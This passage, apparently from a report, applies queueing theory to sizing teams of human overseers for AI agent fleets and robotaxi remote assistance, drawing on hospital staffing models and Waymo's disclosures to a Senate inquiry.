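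The square-root rule still holds when requests arrive in batches of a fixed size, but not when the batches grow with the operation. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a support centre for driverless cars that creates large batches on purpose. When a car approaches a situation it may not be able to handle, the centre simulates many possible futures and sends them to different people, who choose or draw a path for each one before the car gets there. Larger batches cover more futures, and giving the same future to several people makes the answer more reliable.

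Daw and colleagues let the batch size and the staff grow together while batches keep arriving at the same rate. In the limit, the differences between individual handling times average out, and only the timing and size of the batches remain random. The amount of work then falls at a constant rate while everyone is busy and exponentially once some people are free. The required staff is a fixed multiple of the batch size, so growth brings no economy of scale.

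Peakedness gives the same answer. For batches of n requests, the peakedness z is 1 + (n − 1)/2. If one batch arrives per handling time on average, the standard deviation is 71% of the load for batches of either 50 or 500. If requests arrived one at a time at the same loads, it would be 14% and 4.5%. Daw and colleagues warn that a normal approximation may be poor when few batches overlap, because staffing depends on the tail of the distribution. Using data that include California's 2018 reports on driverless cars, they nevertheless conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than a safety driver in every car.

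### Handling times that are not exponential

Exponential handling times are memoryless, so the number of requests present is enough to predict how the queue will behave. With any other distribution, the prediction also depends on how long each person has been working on their current request, which makes the mathematics much harder.

One case stays simple. If every request takes exactly τ, everyone who is busy now will have finished one handling time later. If w requests are waiting now and A new ones arrive during that time, the number waiting at the end is

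$$w'=\max(0,\;w+A-s).$$

With Poisson arrivals and a large team, (A − s)/√R is approximately normal with mean −β and variance 1. The queue, divided by √R, is therefore a random walk that has normal steps and cannot go below zero. For β = 1, van Leeuwaarden and colleagues' formulas for this walk imply that 20% of requests wait, compared with 22% for exponential handling times. The average queue differs more. At a load of 100, it is 1.3 requests instead of 2.2, so the mean wait is 43% shorter.

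If handling times are constant rather than exponential, the probability of delay barely changes, but queues are shorter. The probability barely changes because, with Poisson arrivals, the distribution of the number of requests in the infinite-server model depends on handling times only through their mean.

For other distributions, researchers have proved that the same pattern holds but have not found an equally simple formula. As van Leeuwaarden and colleagues recount, Puhalskii and Reiman first obtained a limit for handling times made of a random sequence of exponential stages. Reed then found a limit for the queue over time that requires only a finite mean handling time. This limit resembles a diffusion, but its drift depends on the queue's whole history, not just its current state as in the Halfin–Whitt diffusion, which makes the long-run distribution very hard to calculate.

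Gamarnik and Goldberg studied the long run in a separate paper from their work on convergence rates. They assumed slightly more than a finite variance for handling times, which rules out distributions with extremely long tails. Under square-root staffing, utilization still approaches 100%, the delay probability stays away from 0 and 1, and the mean wait still shrinks like 1/√R. They also found explicit bounds on the chance of a long wait. The general theory has no counterpart to g(β) that would let a manager calculate the delay probability from a measured distribution of handling times.

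A simple formula does exist for very long queues. Gamarnik and Momčilović consider handling times that take finitely many evenly spaced values, which includes any bounded distribution rounded to the nearest second. For large x, the chance that the queue exceeds x√s falls roughly like

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\beta x}{c_a^2+c_s^2}\right),$$

where c_a and c_s are the standard deviations of the times between arrivals and of the handling times, each divided by its mean. The same exponent appears in the classical theory for a single server.

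With Poisson arrivals (c_a = 1) and β = 1, a queue of 30 requests in a team of 100 gives x = 3. The exponential factor is then 0.2% for constant handling times, 5% for exponential ones, and 14% for calls at the variable end of the range Green and colleagues reported, where c_s² is 2. These factors are not probabilities, because the theorem does not give the constant that multiplies them. They do show that a team with very uneven handling times should expect long queues much more often than the M/M/s model predicts.

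Hong's bound, described earlier, limits the average queue for many of these distributions. With 110 people and a load of 100, the average queue is at most 11 requests. The M/M/s model gives 2.4, so the bound is too loose to set a staffing level. For a more precise answer, a manager can start from the usual β and simulate the queue with recorded handling times.

### People who step away

On-duty people are not always available. Fuentes-Quezada and Pender (2026), in *Queues with Rechargeable Servers*, model delivery drones that sometimes have to recharge after a job, and they suggest that the same model fits medical staff who need time to recover. After each request, a server becomes unavailable with probability p, for an exponential time with mean 1/γ. With λ requests arriving per unit of time, λp absences begin per unit of time. By Little's law, an average of λp/γ servers are therefore away,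 and the load becomes

$$R^*=R+\frac{\lambda p}{\gamma}.$$

The absence works like extra handling time, since it also keeps the person from starting the next request. In the infinite-server model, the number of people busy or away has a Poisson distribution with mean R*, so the margin should be β√R*.

In one of their examples, half of all requests lead to an absence, and each absence lasts ten handling times on average. If R is 100, another 500 people are away on average, so R* is 600. With β = 1, the margin is √600, or about 24.5 people. A manager who adds the average number of absent people but forgets that this number fluctuates would use a margin of √100, or 10, which is 41% of what the team needs. A manager who ignores absences altogether would put 110 people on duty for work that needs more than 600, and on average fewer than 20 of them would be handling requests.

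Absences this long are more realistic for drones than for people. If one request in 20 leads a person to take a nine-minute break and each request takes three minutes, a load of 100 becomes 115 and the margin grows from 10 to 10.7, so nearly all of the extra staff comes from the larger load. This calculation assumes that people work as fast and as well after a break as before it. It leaves out fatigue and declining judgment, which a later section covers.

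The square-root formula for this model is approximate, and Fuentes-Quezada and Pender say it may be inaccurate for delay probabilities between about 2% and 50%, a range that includes most ordinary targets. In that range the system keeps switching between having a queue and having free servers, and the formula describes only the periods with free servers. They calculated the variance of the number of requests present in a small system whose capacity equaled its load. The formula for a system with spare capacity gave 10.0 and the one for an overloaded system gave 18.3, while simulation gave about 14.2. They offer a numerical correction for such cases but leave the model's Halfin–Whitt limit as an open problem.

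Requesters may also give up while waiting. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues report that under square-root staffing, the share who do so shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√R as R grows, while the probability of delay stays strictly between 0 and 1.

### Separate queues with routing

Some teams have no shared queue, and a dispatcher assigns each request on arrival to one person's inbox. The best-known rule, "join the shortest queue", sends the request to the person with the shortest queue. A request can still wait for one person while another is free, but the rule prevents most of the extra waiting caused by separate queues.

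Eschenfeldt and Gamarnik found the Halfin–Whitt limit for this rule. In a team of s people, the number who are free at a typical moment is of order √s, and so is the number who have one request waiting behind the one in progress. Longer queues are so rare that they disappear from the limit. The chance that a new request has to wait is of order 1/√s. With a shared queue, that chance does not shrink as s grows, but each wait gets shorter. The mean wait over all requests is of order 1/√s in both systems.

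The table compares three arrangements for a load of 100, 110 people and a handling time of three minutes.

| | Share that wait | Mean wait of requests that wait | Mean wait of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared queue | 24% | 18 s | 4.3 s |
| Separate queues, join the shortest | at least 2.7% | about 3 min | at least 5 s |
| Separate queues, random assignment | 91% | 33 min | 30 min |

The lower bounds in the second row come from the Erlang B formula. A loss system turns away requests that would otherwise keep people busy later, so with separate queues and the same load, everyone is busy at least as often. Under the shortest-queue rule, a request that finds everyone busy usually waits for one particular person to finish, which takes a full handling time on average.

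Joining the shortest queue therefore keeps nearly all the benefit of sharing if the goal is a short average wait. It is less suitable for work with a deadline, because about 2% or more of requests would wait longer than a minute, compared with fewer than 1% in the shared queue. If the dispatcher can later move a waiting request to whoever becomes free, the separate queues work like a shared one.

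The dispatcher does not need to know the length of every queue. *Routing Information and Stationary Limits in Many-Server Load Balancing* (You, 2026) proves that in the Halfin–Whitt regime many rules have the same long-run limit as joining the shortest queue. A rule has this limit if it sends requests to free people first and, when nobody is free, chooses a queue that tends to be no longer than one picked at random. A dispatcher who assigns requests at random only when everyone is busy meets this condition. Strict rotation fails it because it can send a request to a busy person while others are free. According to van Leeuwaarden and colleagues, the mean wait under rotation does not shrink as the team grows, unless all handling times are equal.

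Routing matters more when the margin is thin. If a large team always has one more person than its load requires, the mean wait in a shared queue approaches one handling time. In You's results, the mean wait is 1.24 handling times when requests join the shortest queue and 2 handling times, or 61.5% longer, when the dispatcher looks only for free people. If the margin grows, but more slowly than √R, the mean wait under either rule is twice as long as in a shared queue.

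The basic model assumes that everyone works at the same speed. *Zero-Waiting Load Balancing with Heterogeneous Servers in Heavy Traffic* (Liu and Ying, 2025) lets every server have a different speed and limits the length of each queue. The dispatcher chooses the shortest queue and breaks ties in favour of the fastest server. The chance of waiting still goes to zero as the system grows, including under square-root staffing. Under square-root staffing, the paper's upper bound on this chance is proportional to the ratio of the fastest speed to the slowest, so a team with a few very slow members has a weaker guarantee.

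### When requesters are not independent

The square root comes from adding up independent demands. If n requesters each create demand with variance σ², the total variance is nσ² and the standard deviation is σ√n. If any two demands have a correlation r, the total variance is instead

$$n\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

With 1,000 AI agents and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is 11 times what it would be under independence, so the margin has to be 3.3 times as large. With 10,000 AI agents, the margin has to be ten times what it would be under independence. A correlation this weak would be hard to notice in the records of any two AI agents.

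A common cause has the same effect when it changes the load itself. Suppose that the average load is R, but that on any given day the true load differs from it by a random amount with standard deviation δR. The variance of the number of busy people in the infinite-server model is then

$$R+\delta^2R^2.$$

The first term is the Poisson variation that the ordinary rule covers. The second grows as R² and is larger than the first once R exceeds 1/δ², which is a load of 100 for daily swings of 10%. The last column of the table assumes that the swings follow a normal distribution.

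| Average load R | Ordinary margin √R | Standard deviation with 10% swings | As share of load | Chance that the day's load exceeds R + √R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 14% | 16% |
| 400 | 20 | 45 | 11% | 31% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 255 | 10% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 10% | 46% |

On the days in the last column, the queue grows for as long as the extra load lasts. At an average load of 10,000, a 10% increase adds 900 requests to the queue in every handling time. Covering one standard deviation would take a margin of about 1,000 people instead of 100, and that margin would have to grow in proportion to the load.

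Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues cite many studies of real service systems in which demand varied significantly more than a Poisson process allows. They also show that forecast errors need the same correction. If the load forecast has a standard error of σ, the margin should be β√(R + σ²). With β = 1, a forecast of 100 and a standard error of 10, the margin is 14 people instead of 10.

Requests from AI agents have obvious common causes. Many agents may run the same software, receive the same faulty update or depend on the same outside service. Driverless cars in one city share its streets and power supply, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Merging teams does not protect against such an event, because every team is busy at once.

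## From the number of AI agents to the number of overseers

The load on a team that oversees AI agents depends on how many agents there are, how often each one asks for help, and how long an answer takes. If each of N agents asks r times an hour and a request takes τ hours, then

$$R=Nr\tau,\qquad s=Nr\tau+\beta\sqrt{Nr\tau}.$$

The product rτ is the average share of one overseer's time that a single AI agent uses. Suppose that an agent asks once every four hours and an answer takes three minutes. Each agent then needs 45 seconds of attention per hour, or 1/80 of an overseer. With β = 1, the rule gives:

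| AI agents | Load | Overseers on duty | Agents per overseer | Utilization | Share of requests waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10 | 14 | 57 | 71% | 4.6% |
| 8,000 | 100 | 110 | 73 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 80,000 | 1,000 | 1,032 | 78 | 97% | almost 0 |

The number of overseers grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, because only the margin grows like √N. From the first row to the last, the number of agents grows 100-fold and the number of overseers 74-fold.

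The number of agents per overseer equals utilization divided by rτ. Since utilization cannot reach 100%, the ratio has a ceiling of 1/(rτ), which is 80 here. A larger fleet brings the ratio closer to this ceiling but does not raise it. Halving rτ would double the ceiling to 160, and the 8,000 agents would then create a load of 50 and need 58 overseers, or one for every 138 agents.

In square-root staffing, the margin of staff above the load grows with the square root of the load, but the whole team does not. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) misstates this when it credits Halfin and Whitt with showing that "staffing levels should scale with the square root of offered load". By that rule, a team of 110 would need to grow only to 348 when its load rose from 100 to 1,000, and requests would then arrive almost three times as fast as the team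 could answer them. The error appears only in the paper's review of earlier work. Its own model uses the Erlang C formula and requires more physicians than the load.

### Keeping the team the same size

If an organisation wants to run many more AI agents with the same overseers, rτ has to fall in inverse proportion to N, because at a fixed β a fixed team can carry only a fixed load.

For 110 overseers to serve 80,000 agents instead of 8,000, rτ must fall tenfold. Each agent could ask once every 40 hours instead of every four, or each answer could take 18 seconds instead of three minutes. The organisation could also combine smaller changes to both, with a request about every 13 hours and answers that take just under a minute. Accepting longer waits would barely help, because the load would still have to stay below 110, and that alone requires rτ to fall ninefold.

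Slower improvement still helps, but the team has to keep growing. If the number of agents doubles every year and rτ falls by 30% a year, the load grows by 40% a year instead of 100%.

The two factors are not equally safe to reduce. A lower r may mean that the agents need less help, or only that they request less of the help they need. A lower τ may come from better tools or from less careful answers. Xiao's model assumes the latter. In it, a physician takes ten minutes to diagnose a patient independently and five to confirm an AI system's suggestion, which halves the load but raises the error rate from 5% to 10%.

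### How often AI agents ask

The four-hour interval is an assumption, and published measurements do not directly give a better value. Most count events per turn or per session, while the formula needs requests per agent per hour. They also come mainly from programming, where the person who answers is usually the one who gave the agent its task.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. If every turn were that short and each reply took another 45 seconds, one person could keep only two agents busy. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

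Many of these stops could not go to a shared pool of overseers. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague request 13% of the time. Answering these questions usually requires knowing what the user wants. Another 12% of stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and 11% were requests for approval. A trained stranger could plausibly handle these, so a pool might take over somewhat less than a quarter of the stops. Each would take an overseer longer than it would take the user, because the overseer has to read what the agent has been doing.

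Counting requests can also miss much of the human work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 programming sessions that open-source developers chose to share. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they responded afterwards with a correction, a rejection or a failure report. If a pool of overseers had to find such errors itself, its load would include the time spent looking for them, even when no agent had sent a request.

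The rule for when an agent must ask for approval can change r more than any improvement in the agent. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Requiring approval only for those actions would produce 1/125 as many requests as requiring it for every action.

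Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, another programming agent, from June 2026. The sessions contained 761 million calls to a language model, or about 58 per session, with nearly one tool action per call. At ten seconds per approval, checking every action would take a person almost ten minutes per session. If the 0.8% figure applied here, there would be about one irreversible action for every two sessions, and checking each for three minutes would average less than a minute and a half per session. The comparison is rough, because irreversible actions may be rarer in programming than elsewhere, but it shows why reviewing only those actions can leave time to examine each one more carefully.

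There is some evidence that agents need less help over time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If the time per intervention stayed the same, that drop would offset a 64% rise in the number of sessions. But Claude Code's total user base then doubled between January and mid-February 2026. These figures cover different groups and periods, so they do not measure the change in total load, but they suggest that the number of agents can easily grow enough to outweigh an improvement of that size. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) also reports growing use of OpenAI's Codex.

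### A waiting agent asks nothing new

The basic formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many agents are waiting. This assumption fails if agents stop work until they get an answer, because a blocked agent sends no new requests.

Queueing theorists call this a closed system, because the same customers keep returning. De Véricourt and Jennings (2008), in *Dimensioning Large-Scale Membership Services*, use the term "membership services" for centres that serve only a fixed group of clients, as in health care, warranties and repair. A fixed fleet of AI agents is such a group.

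The correction again starts from a team that never runs out of people. Each agent works for 1/r hours on average and then occupies an overseer for τ hours. The share of its time that it spends with an overseer is therefore

$$p=\frac{\tau}{1/r+\tau}=\frac{r\tau}{1+r\tau}.$$

With N independent agents, the number of busy overseers has a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). The staffing rule becomes

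$$s=Np+\beta\sqrt{Np(1-p)}.$$

De Véricourt and Jennings write the margin as a coefficient times √N, so their coefficient equals β√(p(1 − p)) here.

In the example, rτ is 1/80 and p is 1/81. The corrected rule gives 13, 109 and 1,019 overseers for the three fleets, while the uncorrected rule gives 14, 110 and 1,032. Nearly all of the difference comes from the smaller load. The load needs this correction only if r is the number of requests per hour that an agent spends working. If a manager takes r from a log of requests per clock hour, the rate already accounts for the time when agents were blocked, and Nrτ is the right load.

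The delay probability changes too. De Véricourt and Jennings proved that it settles strictly between 0 and 1 only if the margin grows like √N, as in the Halfin–Whitt theorem. In the notation used here, their limit is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+b\,\Phi(\beta)/\varphi(\beta)},\qquad b=\sqrt p\;h\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt p}\right),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\varphi(x)}{1-\Phi(x)}.$$

This is the Halfin–Whitt formula with b in place of the β that multiplies Φ(β)/φ(β). Since h(x) is always larger than x, b is larger than β and the delay probability is lower. With β = 1 and p = 1/81, the delay probability is 22.1%, barely below the usual 22.3%. It falls to 20% if agents need an overseer 25% of the time and to 18% if they need one 50% of the time.

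Delays are rarer in a closed system because an agent that is waiting can't make another request. As the queue grows, fewer agents can add to it, so it tends to shrink faster. In the Halfin–Whitt diffusion, a long queue tends to shrink no faster than a short one.

When agents seldom need attention, the correction is small enough for a manager to ignore, but it matters more when they need it often. De Véricourt and Jennings compared the cost-minimizing rule for ordinary queues with the true optimum in a closed system. With 200 users who each needed service half the time, the ordinary rule called for 4 to 41 more people than the optimum, depending on the cost assigned to waiting.

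### When the team is smaller than the load

The finite fleet makes a much larger difference when the team is too small. For 8,000 agents and only 90 overseers, the basic model predicts a queue that grows without limit, but in the closed model the queue levels off.

Ninety overseers complete 1,800 requests an hour, so each of the 8,000 agents gets an answer every 4 hours 27 minutes on average. In that time, the agent works for four hours, spends three minutes with an overseer and waits for the remaining 24 minutes or so. About 710 agents, almost 9% of the fleet, are in the queue at any moment. The shortage of overseers therefore reduces the agents' output rather than creating a backlog that grows without limit.

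Staffing below the nominal load can be reasonable if waiting does no harm. In *Nurse-to-patient ratios in hospital staffing* (2008), de Véricourt and Jennings describe a kind of "super" pooling effect in which, under some standards of care, a large unit needs significantly fewer staff than its nominal load.

The saving disappears if the organisation starts a new agent whenever an old one is blocked. The blocked agents still need answers, and their replacements generate requests of their own. A limit on the number of unfinished tasks, including the blocked ones, restores the closed system.

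Yom-Tov, Sloothaak and van Leeuwaarden (2026), in *The restricted Erlang-R queue*, study systems with such a limit. Customers arrive at random, return for service several times, and then leave. The staffing level follows the ordinary square-root rule, and so does the limit on the number of customers inside:

$$s=R+\beta\sqrt R,\qquad n=\frac Rp+\gamma\sqrt{\frac Rp}.$$

γ sets the spare room for customers, just as β sets the spare staff. For a load of 100 and p = 1/81, R/p is 8,100 and γ = 1 adds 90 places. A system with 110 overseers would therefore have a limit of 8,190 unfinished tasks.

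Yom-Tov and colleagues recommend choosing the number of overseers and the limit on tasks together. If the limit is too low, tasks wait to start while overseers have nothing to do. Turning away tasks that arrive when the system is full keeps it stable at any staffing level, but letting them wait outside requires more capacity because they still have to be done.

### Why one ratio cannot suit units of every size

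Hospitals already have rules that tie staff numbers to patient numbers. California's Bill AB 394 mandates minimum nurse-to-patient ratios. These include one nurse for every two patients in critical care and one for every four in paediatrics, according to *Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in Hospital staffing*, a set of seminar slides on de Véricourt and Jennings's work. De Véricourt and Jennings modelled a medical unit as a closed system in which each patient alternates between needing a nurse and not needing one. They concluded that a fixed ratio cannot give consistently good service in units of different sizes.

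The next table applies their model to patients who each need a nurse a quarter of the time. It compares a ratio of one nurse to three patients with the smallest staff for which at most 20% of requests have to wait.

| Patients | Nurses at one to three | Share of requests that wait | Nurses needed for a 20% target | Patients per nurse at that target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 41% | 3 | 2.0 |
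| 12 | 4 | 33% | 5 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 8 | 23% | 9 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 20 | 9% | 19 | 3.2 |

The same ratio leaves the smallest unit short of staff and gives the largest one more than it needs, because random variation is larger relative to the load in a small unit. The 20% margin in the earlier comparison of growing teams had the same problem. A ratio of one to four would match the load exactly and leave no margin, so about two-thirds of requests would wait, whether the unit had eight patients or several hundred.

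According to the slides, a ratio's inconsistencies also get worse as the target becomes stricter or the permitted wait gets longer. De Véricourt and Jennings reported in *Nurse Staffing in Medical Units* (2011) that their results held in simulations with other service-time distributions, patients who needed different amounts of care, and service times that depended on the delay.

The same problem arises with AI agents, over a wider range of sizes. A ratio of one overseer to about 73 agents suits the fleet of 8,000. At that ratio, a fleet of 800 would get only 11 overseers, the same understaffed team that a single utilization target produced earlier, and 68% of its requests would wait. A fleet of 80,000 would get 1,100 overseers, 68 more than it needs at β = 1.

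Differences in how much attention agents need would matter even more. A legal limit of 50 agents per overseer would be cautious if each agent needed 45 seconds of attention an hour. If each needed 90 seconds, an overseer could handle at most 40, and a team at the legal limit would have more work than it could do. A useful rule would therefore limit waiting or the share of requests that miss a deadline, and require the operator to show from its own request rate and handling time that it has enough people.

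### What a wait costs

The cost-minimizing β depends on the price of waiting, and for AI agents that price varies greatly, even between requests that look alike.

If a wait only leaves software idle, the loss is the value of the delayed work. If an hour of an agent's work is worth a tenth of an hour of overseer time, the earlier cost table gives 103 overseers for a load of 100. After a long pause, the agent may also have to repeat some computation, at a small cost. Liu and colleagues found that Copilot reuses stored computation for an average of 90% of its input within a turn, but less once the turn has ended.

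Waiting costs more if a person is waiting too. If that person is paid as much as the overseer and can do nothing else, the two prices are equal and the number of overseers rises to 108. If other agents depend on the answer, the price should include their lost time. If the agent can work on another part of the task, the wait costs nothing until that work runs out. Such an agent also keeps asking questions while it waits, so the basic formula fits it better than the closed model.

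In a well-staffed pool, fewer agents are stopped waiting for an overseer than are stopped while an overseer handles their request. With 8,000 agents and 110 overseers, about 2.4 agents are waiting at any moment, while 100 are with an overseer. Adding ten overseers could therefore return at most two or three agents to work. Cutting the handling time by 10% would return about ten, provided the answers stayed as good.

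### Actions that become irreversible

A request can also wait longer than what Besanson calls the reversibility window, after which a decision comes too late to prevent or undo harm. Besanson lists four responses when the mean wait exceeds the window: add overseers, change the rule that triggers a request, block the action outright, or refuse it automatically when time runs out.

This approach makes the number of overseers part of the safety design, because whoever chooses the rule for when agents must ask must also decide how many people will answer. But Besanson's formula for the wait uses the request rate of a single AI agent, λₑ, instead of the fleet's total rate.

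For a fleet of 8,000, that mistake changes the answer completely. An agent that asks once every four hours has a rate of 0.25 an hour, and an overseer can answer 20 requests an hour. With those numbers, the formula says that one overseer would be busy 1.25% of the time and that the mean wait would be about two seconds. The true arrival rate is 2,000 an hour, enough to keep 100 overseers busy. The correct formula uses Nλₑ in both places:

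$$W=\frac{C(s,R)}{s\mu-N\lambda_e},\qquad R=\frac{N\lambda_e}{\mu},$$

where μ is the number of requests one overseer can complete per unit of time.

Besanson warns that a tighter rule produces more requests and longer waits, yet recommends tightening it when waits are too long. That can work only if the new rule makes the agent ask earlier, when more of the window remains. If it just makes the agent ask more often, it worsens the shortage.

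A more promising suggestion is to let the agent take the rules into account while it plans, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a decision. Besanson argues that when the queue is saturated, halving the requests in this way can help more than hiring. The calculation for the fleet of 8,000 supports this, since halving the requests would reduce the team needed at β = 1 from 110 to 58.

When the system asks for a ruling matters as much as how long it waits. In Besanson's purchase-order example, no money moves while the order waits, so the order cannot become irreversible in the queue, though the purchase may be late or lost. With 110 overseers and a load of 100, practically no request would reach the ten-minute limit. If the limit were one minute, about 17 requests an hour would run out of time.

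Some of Besanson's checks run only after an action, once its effects are visible. A refusal then comes too late to stop the action that caused the alarm, but it can stop the next one. If the damage grows with time, the system needs an automatic way to undo or contain it until an overseer arrives. If there is no such remedy, the request has to come before the action.

### From people on duty to people on the payroll

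The number of overseers employed is larger than the number on duty:

$$\text{employees}=s\times\frac{\text{hours of cover per year}}{\text{hours on duty per employee per year}}.$$

Suppose an overseer works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, after holidays, sickness and other leave, for a total of 1,840 hours. If breaks, training and meetings take 15% of that time, 1,564 hours remain for answering requests. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which requires 5.6 employees.

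Keeping 110 people on duty for the fleet of 8,000 AI agents requires about 616 employees. That is 73 agents for each overseer on duty but only 13 for each one employed. A service that runs only eight hours a day, on weekdays, needs 1.33 employees per post, or about 147 in total.

If the number of active agents changes during the day, the manager should apply the staffing rule to each period and add up the hours. With 8,000 agents for twelve hours and 800 for the other twelve, the rule gives 110 posts in the busy period and 14 in the quiet one, which takes about 347 people on the payroll. The quiet period needs about an eighth as many overseers as the busy one, although it has only a tenth as many agents.

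## Remote assistance for robotaxis as a working example

Robotaxi companies already run pools of overseers. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet and runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has published enough about its pool for some comparison with the theory, although it keeps its request rate secret. Much of the detail comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 to ask how many people help their vehicles, where those people work and how often they step in. His office collected the replies in a single file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and includes Waymo's letter of 17 February.

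### How Waymo's pool works

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but when one encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, and the system matches it with a free person who is certified for that type of request. The person may simply need to check whether the car is clean or occupied, or may need to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software then decides whether to use the advice. The person returns to what Waymo's letter calls the "work assignment pool" and takes the next request from any car, rather than watching a particular car or group of cars.

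This is close to the single shared queue of the M/M/s model, except that a Waymo car keeps trying to resolve its problem while it waits. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem before a person has answered, which makes the request similar to a caller hanging up. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the load, which depends on how much time people spend on them, including those the car resolves partway through. On an ordinary day this also keeps the queue short, because a longer wait gives the cars more time to resolve their problems without help.

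The average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time a person needs to review the scene and reply. One-way transmission between a car and a remote site typically takes 150 milliseconds if the site is in the US and 250 milliseconds if it is overseas. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats the extra delay overseas as a safety risk because danger on the road can arise within tenths of a second. Waymo responds that its cars avoid collisions without help and send requests for other purposes. Either way, an extra tenth of a second hardly affects staffing.

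About 70 people are on duty worldwide at any given time, split about evenly between the United States and the Philippines. They work at four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day, gives this figure along with the size of the fleet, which is 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. This works out to about one person on duty for every 43 vehicles.

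### What 70 people on duty imply about the load

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles and every 34 rides. Even if they were all busy all the time, the average ride could take at most 106 seconds of their attention.

The ratio of 70 to 3,000 supports the claim that people spend little time on each ride, but it is weak evidence of how often the cars ask for help. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the same 70 people could deal with five requests on every ride. The ratio is therefore weak support for the conclusion drawn from it by Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of social and technical progress, that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input.

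If each ride generated only one 20-second request, the load would be just 13, and the square-root rule with β = 1 would give a staff of 17. A company might still keep 70 people on duty to cover the busiest hours, staff several certification levels or keep a reserve for emergencies.

For a worked example, suppose that Waymo staffs by the rule with β = 1. This is purely hypothetical, since the company has not disclosed how it sets its numbers. Solving

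$$70=R+\sqrt R$$

gives a load of about 62, a margin of 8 people and a utilization of 89%. About 24% of requests would have to wait, though very briefly if each takes only seconds to handle.

### How certification divides the pool

Each of Waymo's overseers can take only the types of request they are certified for, so they do not quite form one pool. The most senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States. Its members respond to collisions, talk to riders and the police, and arrange towing. If all of them are busy, an idle overseer in the Philippines cannot respond to the next collision.

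The number of extra people such a division requires depends on how much the groups can help one another. Suppose that the hypothetical load of 62 consists of 50 for routine requests and 12 for complex ones. At β = 1, two separate groups would need 58 and 16 people, for a total of 74, a modest increase over the 70 needed by a single group. If senior staff also take routine requests when they have nothing else to do, the number needed is between 70 and 74.

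Unlike the certification levels, the sites provide backup for one another. Waymo says that if one fails, the system automatically reassigns its work to another and the company can bring in more people. The square-root margin alone would not cover such a failure. If each site had a quarter of the staff, losing one would leave 52 or 53 people for a load of 62. To still have 70 people after losing a quarter of the team, a company needs 94 on duty. This kind of reserve grows in proportion to the team.

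### From 3,000 vehicles to 20,000

The fleet has grown since February. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and more than half a million paid rides a week. The most recent public staffing figure is still from February.

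The next table continues the hypothetical example. It starts from 70 people for 3,000 vehicles and rounds every team up to a whole person.

| Vehicles | Staff in proportion to fleet | Square-root rule, same requests per vehicle | 10% fewer requests per vehicle | Half as many requests per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94 | 92 | 84 | 48 |
| 8,000 | 187 | 179 | 162 | 92 |
| 20,000 | 467 | 435 | 393 | 222 |

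At 20,000 vehicles, the rule saves 32 people out of 467, or about 7%. The margin is only 11% of a team of 70, so growth could never save more than 11%. A 10% fall in requests per vehicle would save another 42 people, more than the 32 saved through scale. Requests per vehicle would have to fall by 85% for the same 70 people to serve 20,000 vehicles.

Waymo says that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that it expects this to continue and staffing to change accordingly. It plans staffing from internal records of requests by city and time of day. It withholds the request rate and the ratio of overseers to vehicles as confidential business information, although the average ratio can be calculated from its published fleet and staffing figures. If each car drives more miles a day, requests per vehicle will fall by less than requests per mile.

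None of the other six companies would disclose its rate either, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Motional, which develops robotaxis and runs a remote centre in Las Vegas, came closest to giving a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding things. If all other kinds of request had stayed as common as before, the total would have fallen by 89%. But their frequency may have changed too, so we can't work out the actual change in the total from the shares alone.

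### What other companies do when nobody is free

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave the reply most directly relevant to queueing. It monitors in real time how busy its overseers are at each centre. If they have too much work, it can call in more people, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders.

In the last measure, the company adjusts the size of the fleet to suit the team. This resembles the limit on unfinished tasks in the model of Yom-Tov and colleagues, and it protects the service even when the forecast is wrong. But it works slowly, because a car with a rider has to finish its trip or find somewhere to stop, and it may need help with either.

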